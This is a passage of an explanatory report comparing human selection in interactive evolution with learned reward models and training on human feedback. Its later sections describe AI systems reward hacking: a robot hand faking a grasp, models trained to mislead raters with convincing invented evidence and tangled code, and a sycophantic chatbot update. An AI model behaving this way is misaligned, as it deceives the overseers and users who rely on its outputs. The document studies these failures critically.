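| Users who branched from it | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Children that were themselves top-rated | 0.09 | 0.37 |

A top-rated picture had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, which Secretan and colleagues say justifies promoting promising pictures. But four times as many users had also branched from it. Dividing the last row of the table by the one above gives 0.33 top-rated children per branching user for pictures in general and 0.34 for top-rated ones. The comparison is rough, because one user can branch from the same picture several times, but it suggests that top-rated pictures did better mainly because more people worked on them, not because they were much better starting points.

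By the same figures, Picbreeder would have missed about half of its favourites if people had bred only from top-rated pictures. The 763 top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, so about 280 of the 763 had a top-rated parent. Across all of the some 7,500 pictures the average was 0.09, which implies that about 675 of the 763 had a parent of any kind. That leaves roughly 390 whose parent was an ordinary picture, and about 90 that somebody bred from a random start. Secretan and colleagues conclude that a site should keep every picture, since any of them might have a highly rated child.

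This does not show that disliked pictures make good ancestors. A picture needed three ratings to enter the top-rated category, and the median picture received one, so most pictures outside it may have gone unnoticed. Somebody also had to like each parent enough to branch from it, even though selection by crowd rating would have excluded these parents. And if people had been able to breed only from top-rated pictures, they would have bred other pictures, some of which might have been just as popular.

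A picture's average rating correlated only weakly with its cumulative generations (0.088), so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. With so few ratings per picture, random differences between raters could be hiding a stronger relationship. But the number of people who branched from a picture also had almost no correlation with its cumulative generations (−0.02 among pictures published in one month of 2009).

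Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the top-rated pictures had more than 20 generations behind them, but those pictures averaged 153.92 cumulative generations, almost the same as the site's average of 151.16. To explain why longer histories did not earn better ratings, they compare the site to traditional art, where people still admire the *Mona Lisa* as much as later work.

The ten users who published the most pictures, about 2% of registered users, published over half of the top-rated ones. Secretan and colleagues treat this as a link between recognition and participation. Part of the link must come from volume, since one user published about a third of everything on the site. The user ranking also rewarded publishing a lot, because it counted successes but not attempts. If the same enthusiasts cast many of the ratings, the top-rated category partly reflects their taste, and newcomers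 might have preferred other pictures.

The tags breeders attached to their pictures give a better idea of what spread. The ten most common were "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Creature", "Fish", "Bird", "Cool Pattern", "Dog", "Animal" and "Ghost", which together covered 1,085 pictures, about 14% of the collection. All but "Cool Pattern" name a creature, real or imaginary, or part of one. The publishing form suggested existing tags as people typed, which would have made common tags more common, and the networks favour symmetry, which suits faces. Still, randomly selected networks did not produce recognisable things, so people must have been picking out whatever began to look alive. Choosing by look suited Picbreeder, because people there only wanted a picture that looked like a fish.

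### Votes for screen savers and shots in a game

Electric Sheep is a screen saver that displays fractal animations called sheep. Viewers vote for the ones they like, and the votes directly guide how a computer breeds new sheep. Scott Draves, who created the system, was inspired by Sims's installations and described it in 2005. Secretan and colleagues criticize it for giving viewers little control over where evolution starts, so a viewer who loves one sheep cannot take it in a direction of their own.

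A viewer who watches a sheep sees everything there is to judge, so a vote probably means the viewer liked it. The absence of a vote is much harder to interpret. Viewers may have disliked the sheep, or enjoyed it and not bothered to vote. It's also possible that nobody saw it, because a screen saver runs when the computer is idle, often with nobody in the room. A vote also reflects a reaction at one moment. Somebody may vote for a sheep that startles them but prefer a quieter one moving in the background all afternoon, and the search will respond to the vote.

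Galactic Arms Race, a space-combat video game from Stanley's research group, evolves its weapons with a version of NEAT. The weapons that players fire most are the ones that reproduce, without any voting. As with breeding by gaze, players never have to stop and judge anything, so the fatigue that limits other kinds of interactive evolution hardly arises.

Players learn more about a weapon by firing it than by looking at it. A player can admire a spectacular weapon that always misses, but after a few fights they will probably switch to one that works. Use reveals properties that a picture would hide, so it narrows the gap between what selectors see and what they want. The same would be true if people chose a chair after sitting in it for a month.

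The number of shots fired can still be a misleading measure of how much players enjoy a weapon. Suppose two weapons are equally enjoyable, but one destroys an enemy in a single shot and the other takes three. A player who uses them equally often against the same enemies fires the weaker one three times as much, so a program that counted only shots would breed from it. Players can abandon a weapon that is much too weak, which limits this bias, but they might not notice a small difference. Players who want to survive may also rely on a weapon that makes the game dull, and the more they use it, the more weapons like it the game will produce.

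## Putting a model of taste between the person and the search

Galactic Arms Race collects choices without extra effort from its players, but most interactive evolution cannot, and people soon tire of choosing. Designers have therefore trained models on people's choices and let the search breed from the candidates the models score highly. A model can score millions of candidates that nobody ever looks at.

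Systems that predict some of a user's ratings still need the person to judge a few candidates in every generation. A model of taste can replace the person for the whole run. This is close to the analytical approach that Takagi contrasted with interactive evolution, except that a computer fits the model to examples of people's choices, so nobody has to work out how people judge. The search then has a fitness function again, so a candidate can score well even if the person would not have picked it.

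### Learned taste in evolutionary art

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks on a user's preferences so that a program could evolve attractive images by itself, similar to those the user had bred in interactive sessions. They tried five kinds of network and reported both successes and shortcomings. A network trained this way can supply more of what the user already liked, but it has little basis for judging pictures unlike any the user has seen. Picbreeder's users made many of their discoveries by noticing such pictures.

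Machado, Romero and Manaris, in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (2008), used famous paintings instead of one user's choices. They trained a network to distinguish the paintings from images their evolutionary program had made. The program and the network then competed, and the network adapted as the images changed, so a trick that worked on one version of the network would not necessarily work on the next.

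Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, compared a learned score with people in the same search, which neither project did. They trained an image generator on 81,444 artworks to turn any list of 100 numbers into a picture, and evolution bred the lists. Each search ran for 25 generations of 15 pictures. In one version, five people rated every picture from 1 to 10, and the average was its fitness. In the other, the fitness came from a network trained on images that hobby photographers had rated.

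Fitness rose in both versions. Hall and Yaman then asked 31 people who had not taken part to choose between evolved pictures and random ones from the same generator. These people preferred the pictures bred on human ratings 60% of the time, but those bred on the learned score only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The automatic search had drifted towards blurred pictures with indistinct shapes.

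The human advantage is modest and based on ten pictures from a single session. The learned score may have been a poor match for the material, since it was learned mostly from photographs and applied to paintings. The model also influenced both versions, because the mutation step made small changes to a picture and kept those that raised the learned score. When Hall and Yaman tested this step separately, people preferred the altered picture 51% of the time.

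### Pictures bred to satisfy a classifier

A person won't judge images for thousands of generations, but a trained network can. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used AlexNet to score images evolved with CPPNs, the same kind of picture-drawing network that Picbreeder used. AlexNet had been trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball", and it gave each image a confidence for every class.

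The search kept the best picture it had found for each class. At each step it picked one of these at random, mutated it, and checked the result against all the classes. The new picture replaced the current best in every class where it got a higher confidence.

After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs, and many pictures reached 99.99%. People could not tell what most of the pictures were meant to be, though Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable ones. They explain that the classifier had only learned to tell classes apart, so a picture needed only the features that distinguished its class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one pattern. Removing some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly, so the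 repetition had been raising it.

Human choice had already produced recognisable pictures with the same encoding, CPPNs. When Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet a selection of Picbreeder's pictures, its first guess was often related to the name the breeder had given the picture. So CPPNs could draw things that both people and the classifier recognised, but a search guided only by the classifier mostly found pictures that people did not recognise. The comparison was not controlled, because Picbreeder's users could breed whatever turned up, whereas the program had to fill 1,000 classes chosen in advance. Some of the program's pictures resembled their class once a viewer knew what it was, and an art museum accepted some of the program's pictures for a competition.

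One remedy is to retrain the classifier with the pictures that fooled it in a new class, as Nguyen and colleagues did. With a smaller network that recognised handwritten digits, evolution still found unrecognisable pictures that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. With a network that classified photographs, the median confidence in the evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, because it had learned to detect pictures drawn by CPPNs, whether or not they looked like anything. A search that used it to avoid unrecognisable pictures would also have avoided many that people liked.

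AlexNet's design dates from 2012, and its top prediction was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs, so the figures apply to networks of that period. It also classified pictures by what they showed, not by whether anyone liked them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave learning from human feedback much of its present form. Its method trains a model to predict which of two results a person would prefer, then uses those predictions as the reward. The aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but would struggle to specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The paper cites Picbreeder as earlier work on optimising with human preferences.

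Three processes run at the same time. The agent, the program learning the behaviour, acts in its simulated world and adjusts itself to earn more predicted reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and says which clip is better, calls them equally good, or reports being unable to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far and sends its updated predictions to the agent.

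The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the person will choose A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

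Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, so a careless click on an obviously worse clip does not drastically change the model.

Contractors answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the task's true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 900 choices carry up to 900 bits, compared with the 78 bits of a 20-generation breeding session. The larger difference is that the reward model applies every past comparison to everything the agent does, while a breeder's click affects one generation.

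The reward model's predictions are reliable only for behaviour similar to what people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented this, because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

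### How far a learned score can be pushed

Pong is an example of over-optimisation, which means pushing a stand-in score so far that the quality it stood for falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the fall begins for language models that answer written requests. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

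The simpler way of optimising is called best of n. The language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues describe how much optimisation this involves by its KL divergence, a measure of how far the picked answers differ, as a group, from what the language model would normally write. For best of n, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

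gold score = d(α − βd),

where a score of 0 is the average for an answer picked at random. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it turns down later. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β. Both coefficients depend on the reward model.

The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to pick from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
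|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 trillion | 26.63 | 5.16 | −0.17 |

In this example, picking the best of 15 answers amounts to about 1.8 nats of optimization, well short of the 6.25 nats at which the gold-standard score peaks. Past that point, picking from more answers keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers the gold-standard score. With a trillion answers to pick from, the winner is worse than an answer picked at random.

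Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Hardly anyone would pick from a billion answers, but reinforcement learning can move just as far by changing the language model itself, since each training step starts where the last one ended. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a similar formula, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

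Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the model may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A breeder's consistent bias towards bright pictures does similar damage. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If half the variation in its scores were noise, about half of any gain in score would still be real, and the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly.

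Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. This complicates Krakovna and colleagues' claim that better search makes gaming worse, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They calculated that periodically replacing the reward model, using fresh comparisons, should raise the final score. This prediction fits the Pong result, but they did not test it.

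The formula doesn't set a limit on breeding by hand, even though a session of 20 picks, each the best of 15, could add up to about 35 nats, which is past the peak in the invented example. Gao and colleagues measured learned scores, not direct human choice. Their reward models scored new kinds of answers after training on old labels, whereas a breeder looks at each new screen. The formula also leaves out people's own errors, because the gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention labellers who choose something that only appears to be what they want, as with the robot hand that seemed to be holding an object.

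*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests. Both papers used an AI model instead of people to measure quality.

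### Image generators trained on human preferences

Text-to-image generators are now also trained with reward models that learned from people's choices between pictures. This training can produce a failure that researchers usually call reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

The pictures drift towards whatever the reward model overvalues. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that one popular reward model, HPSv2, led to oversaturated colours, while another, UnifiedReward, led to unnaturally dark pictures. They blame the way a common training method scores a group of pictures made for the same request, then rescales the scores by how much they vary. After rescaling, four nearly identical pictures that scored 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 count as far apart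 as pictures that scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the training reinforces differences that may mean nothing.

Wang and colleagues instead had a model compare the pictures two at a time and used each picture's share of wins as its reward. They report that this substantially reduced the problem and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%. But similar pictures can also end up with very different shares of wins, since one of four near-identical pictures can win every comparison. The method therefore depends on the comparisons being more reliable than the scores.

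In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one small generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards separately and tracked other measures during training. Each reward mostly improved its own kind of measure. HPS, a preference reward from the same family as HPSv2, made pictures more vivid but less faithful to the request. Rewards for including the requested objects led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Every reward also produced malformed pictures, with duplicated limbs or, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

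To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one malformed and one well-formed picture. HPS scored the well-formed picture higher in only 53% of pairs, close to chance, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in 42%. Because the scores barely penalized extra limbs, training did not discourage them. The researchers then built another reward by refining a written question for a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. This reward scored the well-formed picture higher in 80% of pairs.

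Adding it to HPS training raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Before any of this training, the generator scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics, so by that benchmark even the training that produced the malformed pictures improved it overall.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, using about five million human votes collected on Arena, a site where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. They trained a reward model on the votes and used it to improve a strong generator, FLUX.2-dev. They also tried PickScore, a publicly available preference model. When either model was the only reward, its score kept rising while picture quality soon levelled off and then fell.

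The pictures gained generic decoration and lost things the request had asked for. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a later version and found two recurring faults. Some pictures contained unrequested, garbled writing, such as strings of letters on a napkin. Others looked more like photographs, even when the request named a storybook illustrator's style.

Their main remedies used checklists of yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model answered for each picture. One checklist covered whether the picture included everything in the request. Another covered unwanted additions and applied only when the request seemed to call for strict obedience. An AI judge measured the effect by comparing each trained generator's pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 requests, where a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

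| Training signal | Win rate with Arena's reward model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Checklist of requested content only | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Preferences and that checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Both, plus the check for unwanted additions | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Average of two differently trained generators | 0.660 | 0.626 |

The checklist alone did worse than preferences alone, and the two together did better than either. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, preferences alone made the results much worse, with win rates of 0.266 and 0.334.

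Ban and colleagues also built detectors for garbled writing and unwanted photorealism. When a detector found a fault, it cancelled any positive preference reward for that picture, but a picture without the fault earned nothing extra. With this veto, the win rate with Arena's reward model was 0.635. When they instead gave a bonus for passing the detectors, it was 0.526, presumably because training could exploit the bonus as one more score. The veto did not improve on the 0.642 reached without detectors, but the generators trained with and without it failed on different requests, and averaging the weights of the two gave the best result in the table.

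Finally, Ban and colleagues put the averaged generator on Arena, where people voted without knowing which generator had made which picture. It rated 69 points above the original, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The best version of Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13.

These votes are better evidence than the AI judge's verdicts, but they come from a site that the researchers' employer runs and that also supplied the reward model's training data. They show that the generator had got better at winning votes there, but not whether people would still like the pictures after living with them or whether the site's voters are typical.

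*PAST* (2026) describes reward hacking as an unresolved problem in this field and lists distorted shapes, missing detail and pictures that all look alike among its effects.

### Learning what counts as different

A search that depends on unusual stepping stones works less well when the pictures look alike. Quality diversity avoids this problem by keeping varied candidates, but someone has to define what counts as different. A poor definition can push the search away from what the user wanted, as Kowaliw and colleagues' distance formula shows.

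People can define difference through examples, much as they express preferences. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding and colleagues (2023) learned a measure of difference from people's judgements and used it to guide a quality-diversity search. The learned measure gave better results than measures derived without human input and did about as well as ones that experts had written by hand. In text-to-image generation, it made the pictures substantially more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method and reports that its results were more diverse by people's own standards.

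A learned measure of difference can also be wrong, and a search might fill its collection with pictures that differ by the measure but look the same to people. That would waste space in the collection, but it would do less harm than an error in a single score used to choose every parent, because a search that keeps many kinds of candidate doesn't depend on any one of them.

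## Breeding by hand compared with training on human feedback

Someone breeding pictures and someone rating a chatbot's answers both look at a few candidates and pick the ones they prefer, and a program then produces more of that kind. The two processes differ in how much the program does with each choice and in whom the result affects.

The table compares Picbreeder with the usual way of training AI systems on human feedback, in which a program optimises one system against a reward model. The last column gives the kind of evidence that each difference affects how easily a search can find results that its judges like but that don't serve them.

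| Question | Breeding on Picbreeder | Training on human feedback | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The person who wants the picture | Hired raters, or users whose ratings a company pools | Inferred |
| Does a model stand between judge and search? | No | Usually a reward model | Experiments |
| How much search follows one judgement? | One screen of 15 pictures | Often thousands of steps that nobody watches | Experiments |
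| How many goals are there? | One per breeder, free to change | One mixture of scores for a system that many people use | Inferred |
| Do rejected lines survive? | Unpicked offspring vanish, but published pictures stay open to branching | Training changes the system itself, though developers can save old versions | Inferred |
| Can candidates adapt to the judge's mistakes? | Slightly, over 10 or 20 generations | Yes, over many thousands of steps | Experiments, partly disputed |

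### How much follows from each choice

A selection on Picbreeder produces one screen of pictures. Christiano and colleagues also trained programs to play seven Atari video games, using 5,500 human comparisons to guide 50 million steps of play, or about 9,000 steps per comparison. The training algorithm adjusted the player every 80 steps, or more than 100 times per comparison. The clips that people compared covered about 0.5% of the play. Watching all of it would have taken over 900 hours, while the comparisons took about five.

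People also gave feedback less often as training went on, whereas a breeder judges every generation. By design, people made comparisons about eleven times as often at the start of an Atari run as at the end, although the contractors' uneven working hours made this approximate.

The method is practical because people don't have to watch most of the play, but this also means that an error in the reward model can steer thousands of steps before anyone sees the effect. Studies by Gao and colleagues and by Ban and colleagues support this concern, since the learned score kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Hall and Yaman's small comparison of human ratings with a learned score, in the same breeding program, also favoured the human ratings.

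The evidence on goals and rejected lines is weaker. If one person's choices led a line of pictures astray on Picbreeder, other people could ignore that line or branch from an earlier picture. When a company trains one chatbot for everybody, a flaw in the training scores affects all users at once. The company can return to a saved version, but somebody first has to notice that the new one is worse. This reasoning seems sound to the extent that people can recognise a bad line, but none of the experiments described so far tests it. The quality-diversity experiments showed that keeping odd candidates helps a search reach a target, which is a different benefit.

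### The robot hand

The robot hand that only appeared to hold an object came from the same project as the backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could estimate depth.

OpenAI gives no numbers for the case, such as how many evaluators were fooled or how long the robot trained before it found the trick, so the case shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The fix is still informative because the researchers solved the problem by changing what the evaluators could see.

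Other properties were not visible in the videos. The standard versions of the project's simulated robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people cannot see the forces. A robot could therefore waste effort without losing anyone's approval. The contractors were also instructed to judge only what they saw in each clip.

The contractors were also applying somebody else's criterion by eye, not choosing what they liked, and they would never use the robot. For one robot, the instructions were to favour movement to the right and use height as the tie-breaker. Picbreeder users have no such instructions, so they can't misread them.

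Human judgement still did better than a formula in some of these tasks. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip, and it produced a less elegant flip than under an hour of human comparisons did. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting player beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

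A person breeding robot hands through the same camera would presumably have made the same mistake, though nobody reports having tried it. If one of 15 hands hovered in the right place and none of the others touched the object, the hovering hand would look best.

### Raters misled by trained language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's output. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, both tasks where the right answer is known.

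For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

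Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge the answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. For 250 questions in each task, raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgments.

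| What training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: model of people's judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Answers: model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

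Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, the raters in the first case were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the figures are comparable.

The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after training.

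Training changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder to catch. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes supported both answers at once or cited invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The trained model's programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

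As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness itself. Correctness then improved, and raters approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the damage.

### What the raters' case does and doesn't establish

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the program cut the passages given to the question-answering model from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged the remaining text too short to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

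A model in this position can learn to argue well but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer language model that could handle the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned score rose with it. To find out how much the passage mattered, they kept the newer language model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall while the score rose.

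According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the cuts as realistic, because human judges often lack information. But the 2024 paper doesn't mention the cuts, and a developer would normally treat them as bugs. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't train a model with the full descriptions.

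The human results therefore still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. People who could read the passage, and had money at stake, approved more wrong answers than before. It is much less certain that ordinary training would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has appeared in products trained on users' feedback, but they think Wen and colleagues' paper exaggerates the effect for paid raters.

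Their rerun is also the closest thing here to a controlled test of whether the information available to the judge affects training. Training produced a large gain in accuracy when the passage was restored, but no useful gain when it was missing. Because the language model and the reward model, which acts as the judge, both received different input, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the judge being better informed.

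### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. It did so because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and praised people too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

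OpenAI trains its models on a combination of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

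Before release, the update generally did well on standard evaluations, but none that OpenAI used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much the ratings contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found changes that might explain the flattery. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm by changing those instructions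 the night before it restored the old version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly had different goals from the ones the company wanted.

The people who pressed the buttons also used the answers, which weakens the argument that human choice is safe when the chooser is the user. A flattering answer is pleasant to read, and any harm from acting on it comes after the person has pressed the button. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

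OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer several default personalities, since one could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This choice would make a chatbot slightly more like Picbreeder, where users each pursue their own goals. It would protect people who dislike flattery from the tastes of those who enjoy it, but people who enjoy it could still choose the most flattering personality.

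### Public voting on chatbot answers

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter their own requests and vote on answers from two unnamed models. The site converts the votes into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, and companies use the rankings to advertise their systems. Votes can reflect more than the quality of an answer. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were long-winded, assertive or flattering, and another in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer, worse answers. Formatting may have a similar effect, because readers notice tidy headings and lists before checking the content, but these studies concern length and tone.

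A company can also use the site to test several versions of a model and release the winner, which amounts to one generation of breeding by public vote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best one's score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, while preparing to release Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

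Picking the best of several noisy scores can raise a model's score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But ordinary noise is enough to inflate the best of several scores. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it really was.

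The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one part of the paper, and about 100 points from testing ten in another. LMArena replies that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality, and calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that even this gain disappears as people cast new votes on the released model. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, an AI company with models on it.

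Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model suits voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also tested two versions of a larger model that they had measured as about equally good. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. A company that releases the higher-scoring version may keep much of its lead, because voters may actually prefer it. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". Whether LMArena is right depends on how well voters can tell what serves them from what appeals to them in the minute or so they spend on a vote.

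Meta's experience shows that the two can at least produce different products. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

Training on data from the site had a similar effect in an experiment. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test requests taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and that an AI judge, not people, scores the answers. Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with the site's own rankings. Either way, the model gained little on other tasks, so the gain looks more like learning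 one kind of test than general improvement.

None of this shows that voters received worse answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests, not how well a system performs in long, consequential tasks. Singh and colleagues didn't check whether the winning answers were correct, so their data fit that view but don't test it.

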